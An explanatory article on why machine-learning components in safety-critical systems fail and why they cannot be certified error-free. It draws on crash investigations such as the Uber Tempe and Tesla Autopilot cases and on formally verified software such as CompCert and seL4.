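# Fatal errors by machine-learning systems in safety-critical use: the limits of certification and the role of accident investigation

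## What is a safety-critical system, and what changes when part of it is learned from data?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include railway signals, aircraft flight controls, radiotherapy machines and car brakes. For decades, many of these have run on software that programmers wrote line by line. In machine learning, engineers instead give a computer many examples, and a training program adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match them. Such functions now detect pedestrians in camera images and guide clinicians, and they are beginning to be used in aircraft. Like written software, they sometimes give wrong outputs even when nobody has attacked or misused them, and in these settings one wrong output can kill someone.

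Most of the vocabulary for this is older than machine learning and still applies to it. Automatic emergency braking is an example. A car with this feature monitors the road with a camera, and often radar, and brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. A neural network, which is a kind of learned function, typically interprets the sensor data. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a standard that requires the feature on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and must brake for them at up to 45 miles per hour. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. In November 2026 it proposed delaying the deadline by two years. It cited its own preliminary tests, in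 which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

### From fault to failure

Suppose the network in one such car learned from pictures that include very few people in dark coats at night. One night a man in a dark coat steps into the road. The network gives his shape a low score, so the car's internal map of the road shows no pedestrian, the brake controller sends no command, and the car drives on at 40 miles per hour.

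*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that separate the stages of this case. A *fault* is a defect in a system, here the gap in what the network learned. An *error* is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, here a map with no pedestrian on it. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour that others then encounter, here a car that does not brake.

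A fault can lie dormant for years. The car brakes correctly on every daytime drive, and only a particular input, the man in the dark coat, activates the fault. An error does not always lead to a failure. The network examines many pictures each second, so it may detect in the next picture what it missed in the last, or the radar may detect an obstacle that the camera missed. Even a failure may hurt nobody. If the driver brakes in time or the man jumps back, the event is a near miss, which means it could have caused harm but did not.

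Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which leaves analysts to judge where to stop looking. In a written program they can often point to a line of code, but in a network there is usually no single number to blame. One analyst may fault the choice of pictures and another the decision to sell the car for use at night, and these answers lead to different repairs.

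Failure, too, involves judgement, because the yardstick is what the system is for, and the written specification may describe that badly. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the work of a US expert committee, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy wind in 1993. The software blocked reverse thrust until the landing gear on both sides was under compression. The aircraft skimmed along the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, ran off the end and hit an embankment. The software had met its specification perfectly. The specification rested on an assumption that turned out to be false, namely that an aircraft without both sides compressed must be in the air. (The official inquiry blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing.)

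The committee held that misunderstood requirements cause the largest share of software failures and coding mistakes only a tiny proportion. It also complained that reliable data on software failures hardly exist, so its claim rests more on professional experience than on counts. Test requirements can contain mistakes too. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which amended NHTSA's braking standard in November 2024, corrected an error in the test scenario for an obstructed pedestrian crossing the road.

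### Fixed defects, random triggers

The car might also miss the man because its camera has broken. That would be a *random failure*, caused by wear or chance. Engineers can measure how often cameras fail by running a thousand of them for a year and counting how many break. They can also fit a second camera of the same model as a backup, since two cameras seldom break at the same moment.

A *systematic failure* results from a system's design, specification or training, and it recurs whenever its trigger does. If a neural network misses a man in a picture, an identical copy will miss him too, so adding one doesn't help. Avižienis and colleagues make this point about duplicated hardware and software in general. Identical channels protect against physical faults, assuming that parts fail independently, but protection against a reproducible design fault requires channels that separate teams have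 designed differently.

Software fails only systematically, because it has no parts that wear out. Given the same input and stored state, it returns the same output, whether a programmer wrote it or a training program produced it. Some programs degrade as they run, for instance by filling up memory, but a design fault causes this too, and a restart only hides the fault for a while. If the computer running the software breaks, that is a hardware failure.

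Yet its failures look random from the outside, because the world supplies the triggers at random. Let F be the set of situations in which the software fails, and let Q be the probabilities with which different situations come up in use. The chance of a failure on any one occasion is then

P(failure) = Q(F),

that is, the total probability that a situation from F comes up. F stays the same until somebody changes the software. Q varies with the season, the city and the driver's habits. It follows that a failure rate never belongs to software alone; it belongs to the software together with its surroundings. In large programs the triggers are often rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which Avižienis and colleagues describe as very hard to reproduce. To a mechanic, such a fault can resemble a loose wire.

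This distinction limits what a self-check can detect. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, NHTSA's November 2026 proposal would also set procedures to verify that braking systems can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Such a check can detect a dead camera, but a network that misses a pedestrian is still running normally, so the car can't detect the error unless another component's output conflicts with the network's.

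### Risk, and what a certificate records

A *hazard* is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian without braking. Braking for no reason is also a hazard. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking press, recounts drivers' complaints of systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass. It also describes an NHTSA investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints of braking when nothing was in the way. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Making a system quicker to brake tends to reduce the risk of hitting a pedestrian but increase the risk of needless braking.

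*Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The National Research Council illustrates this with a railway signal. People might tolerate a false "stop" once every 10,000 hours (about 14 months of continuous running), because it only delays a train. They would tolerate a false "go", which can kill, only once every 100 million hours (more than 11,000 years). Many industries generalise this by sorting failures into levels of severity and setting a maximum acceptable probability for each level. Aviation, for example, grades components from A to E and demands the most rigorous development for A. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the planned safety measures are in place. It is not zero, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

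*Certification* is the formal finding that a product meets stated requirements. An independent authority may make this finding, or, as the National Research Council notes, the maker may certify its own product. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. In the notice that Land Line quotes, NHTSA worries that the present deadline may leave manufacturers unable to certify, and therefore to legally sell, some vehicles. For automatic braking, certification means that the car meets performance requirements under specified test conditions, not that it will brake for every pedestrian on every street.

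A proof shows by logic that a statement holds in every case its premises cover, for example that a brake controller always sends its command within a tenth of a second of receiving a pedestrian alert. The National Research Council splits the argument for a system's safety into two steps. The first goes from the program to its behaviour at its interface, and mathematics can in principle cover this step completely. The second goes from that interface to what happens on the street, and here experts have to judge assumptions about brakes, road surfaces and people. A certificate for a whole car has to rest on both steps, so a proof of the first is not enough.

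Those assumptions matter a great deal. In another of the committee's examples, an industrial protection system may fail at most once in every thousand demands, and its designers expect no more than ten demands a year, so it should fail at most once a century on average. If the plant actually makes 200 demands a year, the expected interval between failures drops to five years, even though the software has not changed. In such a case, the committee advises withdrawing the system, or protecting the plant in some other way, until engineers have re-examined the evidence.

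### Training, testing and the conditions of use

To train a pedestrian detector, engineers start with pictures in which people have marked every pedestrian. The network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. For each picture the training program computes the network's output, measures how far it lies from the human label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. Over many rounds it searches for weights θ that make the average discrepancy small:

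(1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is a picture, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the network's output, L the measure of discrepancy and n the number of pictures. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The examples largely take the place of the specification used for written software, so gaps in them limit what the network can do.

Engineers then test the network on pictures they kept out of training. The score is an average over those pictures. In the notation above, it estimates the probability of F under the mix of situations in the test set, which may differ from the mix on the road.

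The same network can miss a far larger share of pedestrians in use than in testing, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the test pictures contain 10,000 pedestrians and the network misses 50, a miss rate of 0.5 per cent. Only 200 of the pedestrians wear dark clothes at night, but this group accounts for 40 of the 50 misses. The network thus misses 20 per cent of this group and about 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If a delivery firm then uses the car for night work in a district where half the pedestrians are in this group, the miss rate rises to about 10 per cent, twenty times the figure on the test report.

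This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. It can happen slowly, as fashions and street furniture change, or overnight, when a company starts selling the system in a new country.

One defence is to limit the conditions in which the system operates. The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its makers intend a system to work. The National Research Council gives the example of an airborne collision-avoidance system that may dependably separate two aircraft approaching each other below the speed of sound, yet become undependable at twice that speed or when a third aircraft joins the conflict. A stated domain excludes some of the situations in Q, but it doesn't determine how often each of the remaining ones occurs. "Urban roads, day and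 night, up to 45 miles per hour" covers both the test set and the delivery district, so the firm's drivers can stay inside the domain all night and still encounter a different mix of situations from the test set.

Hand-written software can also fail when its surroundings change. The National Research Council recalls that the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable, but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about flight conditions no longer held. An engineer who reuses written code can at least ask for a list of the conditions it depends on, even if the list is incomplete. But nobody explicitly chose many of the assumptions in a learned component. A network might depend on people wearing light-coloured clothing, for example, just because of the pictures it was trained on, and its makers may learn of this only when they test for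 that weakness or when the car fails to detect someone.

### Two readings of one claim

Engineers often say that no complex system can be certified error-free. They use "error" loosely to include faults, and the claim can mean two different things.

On one reading, errors always exist. Avižienis and colleagues take this view, arguing that because faults are unavoidable, systems are "never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure". Experience supports them, since processor makers typically keep finding and listing design faults for as long as a chip is in use. But this is a generalisation from past systems, and it need not hold for components so small that a tester can try every possible input, because such a test amounts to a proof. For a learned detector, this reading needs little argument, since any test score below 100 per cent already shows errors.

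The other reading is that nobody can show that a system has no errors, even if it has none. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal the presence of errors but not their absence, a remark the National Research Council repeats. A complex program has so many possible internal states that even years of use by millions of people may never reach some of them. A certificate of freedom from error would be false on the first reading, while on the second it could be true but would be unfounded.

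The second reading matters most here, because regulators have to decide on evidence. The National Research Council places the burden of proof on the developer and treats software as "guilty until proven innocent". The makers of the braking system know that its network misses some people, but they cannot rule out that an undiscovered miss will get past both the radar and the driver and kill someone. When the regulator has to decide, a car with such a flaw that no test has yet triggered can have the same test record as a car without one.

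## How have machine-learning systems contributed to deaths?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The street was part of a loop that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an *automated driving system*, meaning automation intended to do all of the driving under the conditions it was designed for. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed the system and was still developing it, so an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the system's decisions almost to the tenth of a second.

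### Tempe, second by second

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her next. The trouble began when the system repeatedly changed its classification of her without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle | none |
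| 5.2 | 45 | other | staying still |
| 4.2 | 45 | vehicle | staying still |
| 3.9 | 45 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | vehicle and other, alternating | still and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | staying still |
| 2.5 | 45 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | other | still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

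To predict where an object would go, the system combined a typical goal for that kind of object with its tracking history, a list of its previous locations. It assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded the history and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal either, so the system assumed they would stay still. The system therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of unrelated objects, some stationary and some travelling along the lane beside the car.

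Uber's system might have predicted the path correctly if it had consistently used the label "pedestrian". Its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians, but it could still extrapolate a pedestrian's path from measured movement while the label stayed the same.

The changing labels were the model's error in the everyday sense. Uber's designers chose to have the system erase the history, and that did at least as much damage. If the system had kept the history, her successive positions would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever the system called it.

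The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 70 per cent of the acceleration of gravity) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alarm, planned a gentle slowdown and hit the woman at 39 mph.

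The limits on braking mattered as well as the one-second delay, which is the best-known detail of the case. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, longer than the time it had left. Even if it had started braking at once, it would have slowed by only about 8 mph within those limits.

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system took control. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because Volvo had not designed the brake controller to choose between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and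 had an interest in a favourable result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she had a television programme streaming on her phone. In-car video shows her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction. From sight lines and braking tests at the site, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. The dashcam footage makes the road look darker than it was. In a night-time re-enactment, a police officer could see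 a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars but left the remaining operator as the only human safeguard. Cameras filmed the operators, and although supervisors rarely watched the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so the company knew about the problem. It also knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to expect this. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety.

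The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

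The list puts the operator first because she was the last person who could have prevented the crash, not because she was most to blame. Under its own rules, the agency does not assign blame. The same investigators wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. A company that relies on a human monitor and removes the colleague who might have prompted her to pay attention should expect the monitoring to fail.

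The NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

### Autopilot

Uber's operator was an employee testing a prototype. In most of the other well-documented cases, a customer was using *driver assistance*, automation that a human driver must supervise at all times. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known example, keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead, relying heavily on learned image recognition.

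In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. The car ran underneath the trailer and its driver died. Tesla had not designed that version of Autopilot to brake for vehicles crossing from the side, so the system met its specification but still failed to prevent a fatal crash, like the Airbus software at Warsaw. The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes. It also criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers disengage from driving for long periods.

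NHTSA also investigated Autopilot and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. It stressed that the system required the driver's "continual and full attention". It noted that Tesla had introduced a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored Autopilot's alerts lost the use of it for the rest of the drive.

In the March 2018 crash at Mountain View, California, by contrast, Autopilot itself steered a Model X left out of its motorway lane and into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit. The car accelerated and struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The NTSB attributed the steering to the limits of Autopilot's lane-keeping and found that the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. It criticised Tesla's monitoring of drivers as ineffective. A crash cushion in front of the barrier might have saved him, but the state had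 not yet repaired it after an earlier collision.

A year later, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph drove under a truck crossing the highway, in a crash much like the one at Williston. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. This time the NTSB also faulted Tesla for not restricting the system to the conditions it was designed for, and faulted NHTSA for having no way to check that carmakers built in adequate safeguards. The board has closed all three cases.

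In August 2021, NHTSA opened a new inquiry after a number of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles that had stopped to attend to earlier accidents, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. NHTSA published the results in April 2024 in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*.

That review covered 956 crashes, a figure that is easy to misuse because it counts every crash in which somebody initially alleged that Autopilot had been in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash. Those 377 included 15 of the 29 fatal crashes. Of the other 14, one involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance product. In the remaining 13, which killed 14 people, the front of the car hit something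 in its path.

NHTSA then asked whether an attentive driver could have done better. It had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to measure how long the hazard had been in view. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with suitable logs, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

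NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar products from other carmakers and called Tesla an outlier, because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where the system would operate. When a driver nudged the steering wheel, the car resisted, and then Autosteer, its steering feature, switched off. The other systems tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

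This is strong evidence about drivers and much weaker evidence about the learned software. NHTSA measured what a person could have seen but did not publish what the car's software had detected in each crash. The counts don't yield a crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that fire an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. The review also couldn't count the times an attentive driver corrected Autopilot and no crash followed.

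NHTSA closed the inquiry on 25 April 2024, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and that it announced a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

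### The Xiaomi crash in China

On the night of 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire. The three university students inside died. CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi discloses logs after SU7’s fatal crash that killed 3 students* (2025) called the crash the first reported fatality involving a Xiaomi car.

Most of what is publicly known about the car's behaviour comes from logs that Xiaomi chose to release. The company said the car was travelling at 116 km/h in a driver-assistance mode called Navigate on Autopilot. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. Fortune's *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (2025) reported that the system had warned the driver about taking her hands off the wheel, and then warned of an obstacle seconds before the impact. TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation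 as company shares data* (2025) reported that she took over and tried to slow down, but the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h.

Accounts of those last seconds differ. A Chinese newspaper article, *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) ("Three questions about the terrible Xiaomi SU7 crash"), put the car about 64 metres from the obstacle when the warning came and the impact one second after the driver took over. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* put the impact three seconds after she took over. Both cannot be right, since even at 97 km/h a car covers about 80 metres in three seconds. If the 64-metre figure is correct, she had roughly two seconds between the warning and the impact. A car braking hard on a dry road needs nearly 60 metres to stop from 116 km/h, which would have left her almost no time to react and brake. In that case, handing her control made her responsible for the crash without giving her a realistic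 chance of preventing it.

The newspaper also reported that automatic emergency braking never triggered. The car was a version without lidar, and Xiaomi said that its emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones and roadwork barriers. The failure to brake may therefore have been a limit of the specification, as at Williston. The released data do not explain the system's late warning. The image-recognition network may have identified the closed lane too late, or it may have identified the closure in time and the planning software reacted slowly.

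Officials in the city of Tongling set up a special investigation team, according to Shen in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. Pandaily's *Three Dead in Xiaomi SU7 High-Speed Collision and Fire Incident* reported that the city's emergency bureau classed the crash as a single-vehicle traffic accident rather than a "production safety incident". No official finding on the cause has come to light since. The public in China usually can't see accident reports or forensic findings, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash* (February 2026). Even without a published finding, regulators were finalising stricter rules for driver assistance by July 2025, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

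The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public register of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Three days after the crash, one of these summaries, OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025), attributed the deaths to a "malfunction", although nobody had established that there was one. Anyone who uses such registers to count deaths caused by AI will count this as a confirmed case.

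The cause of a crash can also differ from the cause of the deaths. The families asked why the car had burned and whether its doors had locked. In another SU7 crash, in Chengdu in October 2025, official findings indicated that the impact had cut power to the door handles, and the driver died in the fire. Police suspected him of driving drunk, at 167 km/h. The Hindustan Times account does not mention driver assistance, so the Chengdu death does not belong in a count of deaths involving machine learning.

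### Medical devices

The evidence is even weaker in medicine. US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and the agency publishes these reports in a searchable database. This deliberately low threshold brings in early warnings, but the FDA cautions that a report does not prove the device caused the harm. Reports can be incomplete, several may describe the same event, and the person filing one often does not know which part of the device went wrong.

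A Reuters investigation of February 2026 examined TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The maker added a machine-learning feature in 2021. In about three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 further reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

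A before-and-after count of reports cannot separate the effect of the new software from everything else that changed. If hospitals used the system in many more operations after 2021, reports would have risen even with the old software, and publicity and lawsuits also prompt people to report. If the screen shows an instrument in the wrong place, the fault might lie in the learned component, the tracking hardware, or a poor match between the scan and the patient's head on the table. The surgeon also decides how far to trust the display when it conflicts with the anatomy. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a causal link and that the reports show only that the device was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair description of what such reports can establish, but it does not show that the software is safe. The lawsuits may bring out the technical records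 needed to determine whether it is.

### Was it the model?

The model's error was one of several conditions without which the woman killed in Tempe would probably have lived. A correct and stable label would probably have led the system to predict her path. She would probably also have lived if the system had not discarded its tracking history, if the Volvo's own braking system had not been disabled, if the operator had not been looking at a phone, or if a second operator had been in the car. People who say that an AI killed someone usually mean that a better output would have saved a life. That is true of Tempe, but calling the model's error the cause leaves out most of what the NTSB found.

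The phrase is closer to literally true of Mountain View, where the system steered the car out of its lane. It fits Williston and Delray Beach less well, because the cars there failed to brake for something that Tesla had not designed them to brake for. In those crashes, the decision to sell the system for use on roads with crossing traffic deserves at least as much attention as the image recognition. For the Xiaomi crash and the TruDi injuries, nobody outside the companies can yet say whether the learned component produced a wrong output.

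NHTSA's review found that drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks for engagement, so Tesla's software was classifying drivers as attentive when they were not watching the road. When a system is supposed to catch a driver's lapse and doesn't, the lapse is partly a product of the system. This weakens an argument carmakers might make, that the driver's inattention is a separate and decisive cause because driver assistance comes with a clear instruction to pay attention.

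The companies also had warnings. Uber had already caught operators using their phones. Tesla had the Williston crash as a warning, and the Delray Beach crash followed within three years. In July 2023 a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it. Tesla had changed both its sensors and its software by then, so the fault was not necessarily the same, but in all three crashes a truck was across the road and the driver did not react in time.

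## Can a complex system be proved free of errors?

The claim that nobody can certify a complex system as error-free usually rests on one of four arguments, drawn from the theory of computation, the number of possible inputs, the assumptions behind every proof, and the sociology of accidents. Programmers have proved some substantial programs correct, so any version of these arguments that rules out such proofs must be wrong.

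### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. The result holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as returning the square of the input.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program computes squares. For any program A and input i, we can write a program T that takes a number n, runs A on i, ignores the result, and then returns n². T computes squares if A stops on i, but returns nothing if A runs forever. The checker's answer for T would therefore show whether A stops on i. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for every program and every input, so the checker cannot exist.

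Rice's theorem limits what a single procedure can do if it has to work for every program. It is still possible to prove that one particular program computes squares, and the proof takes a line if the program multiplies n by itself. Programmers can also write in a restricted style that makes proof easier, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A regulator could reject all braking software that such a checker failed to approve. Rice's theorem allows this, though it would exclude some correct programs.

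The theorem also concerns computers with unlimited memory. A real brake controller has a finite memory, so in principle a checker could work through every state the controller can reach, although the number of states makes this difficult in practice.

### Too many cases to test

A function that takes two 32-bit numbers as inputs has 2³² possible values for each, and so 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take

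2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years.

At a billion tests per second, one computer could test every value of a single 32-bit input in about four seconds. With two such inputs, a million computers sharing the work would need about five hours to test every combination, and with three they would need 2.5 million years. Testers also cannot infer the results they skip, as they could estimate how a beam behaves under two tonnes after loading it with one and then three. Software is not continuous, as Jackson points out in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), so a correct answer for one input does not guarantee a correct answer for the next.

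A proof can cover all the cases without listing them, because it uses the structure of the program. Suppose a function swaps two 32-bit numbers, a and b, in three steps. It replaces a with a XOR b, then b with a XOR b, then a with a XOR b, where XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each bit of the result depends only on the two bits in the same position. Two bits have only four possible combinations, and the swap works for all four, so it works for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers. Proofs of larger programs are far longer, and programmers use a computer to check every step.

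### CompCert: a compiler with a proof

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. A mistake in the compiler can introduce an error into a program whose source code is correct. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C. Its developers proved that the instructions it produces behave as the source code specifies. In 2011 their proof covered the stages that transform and optimise the code, but not all of the front end, which reads the source code and prepares it.

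Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program must have exactly one correct result, so Csmith avoids 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the numbers printed. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. This method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer.

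Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a five-line function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255.

The researchers also found bugs in CompCert. Six were mistranslations in its unproved front-end code. Two more came from the developers' formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions containing numbers that were too large, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. But the researchers found none of the optimisation errors that had turned up in every other compiler. They spent about six years of processor time looking for mistranslations in CompCert's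 newest version and found none, whereas a few hours had been enough to find them in each commercial compiler.

The contrast is good evidence that the proof removed errors from the parts it covered, though six years of random tests cannot show that no errors remain. The errors that did turn up were in unproved code and in a mistaken description of the hardware, as one would expect.

Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later reported in a blog post, *Trust, But Verify*, that he had run another two million random programs through newer versions of CompCert without finding a mistranslation. With their optimisers switched off, the ordinary compilers GCC and Clang made only one mistake between them. Xavier Leroy, CompCert's main developer, replied that Csmith had also found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. Such failures are a problem for anyone who needs the program, but they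 do not contradict the proof, which concerns the instructions CompCert produces, because CompCert produces none when it stops.

### seL4: a kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 the developers of a small kernel called seL4 completed a proof that its C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. They have since extended the proof to the machine instructions for some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024.

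The seL4 project says that nobody has found a defect of this kind in the proved code in more than 15 years of testing and use. This is the project's own count, but it is more credible because the project also reports defects in every class of kernel code that the proof leaves out, including the code that starts the system.

Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's developers, reports in *seL4* that the proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. By that rule, a specification ten times as large would take about 1,100 person-years. Splitting it into ten independent modules might cut this to 110, but Heiser considers such a saving highly optimistic. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. The size argument against proof therefore still has force because of the effort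 required, although size does not make proof impossible.

In the same article, from March 2026, Heiser wrote that the proof rules out crashes of the kernel, provided its assumptions hold. Four months later the developers fixed a critical crash that affected every earlier version. According to the seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0, a program with the right permissions could request cache maintenance (an operation on the processor's fast temporary memory) for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel did not check for this, and the resulting fault crashed the system. The flaw was present even in some configurations with a completed proof.

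The theorem was still true, because it rested on the stated assumption that the cache operations worked correctly. But the flaw could crash users' systems. The proof had not revealed it, and neither had more than a decade of deployment and a large set of tests.

### The specification and the world

Developers can replace some assumptions with proofs, as the seL4 team did for the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware all work correctly. It argues that researchers could in theory eliminate all the specific assumptions on the list, but that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. A faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory, can make a program fail even if it has been proved correct.

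The specification can also be wrong. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an account of the original seL4 work, warns that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Programmers can narrow this gap by proving further properties of the specification. The seL4 team did this for security, proving, for example, that one program cannot alter another's data without permission. But as Heiser points out, nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

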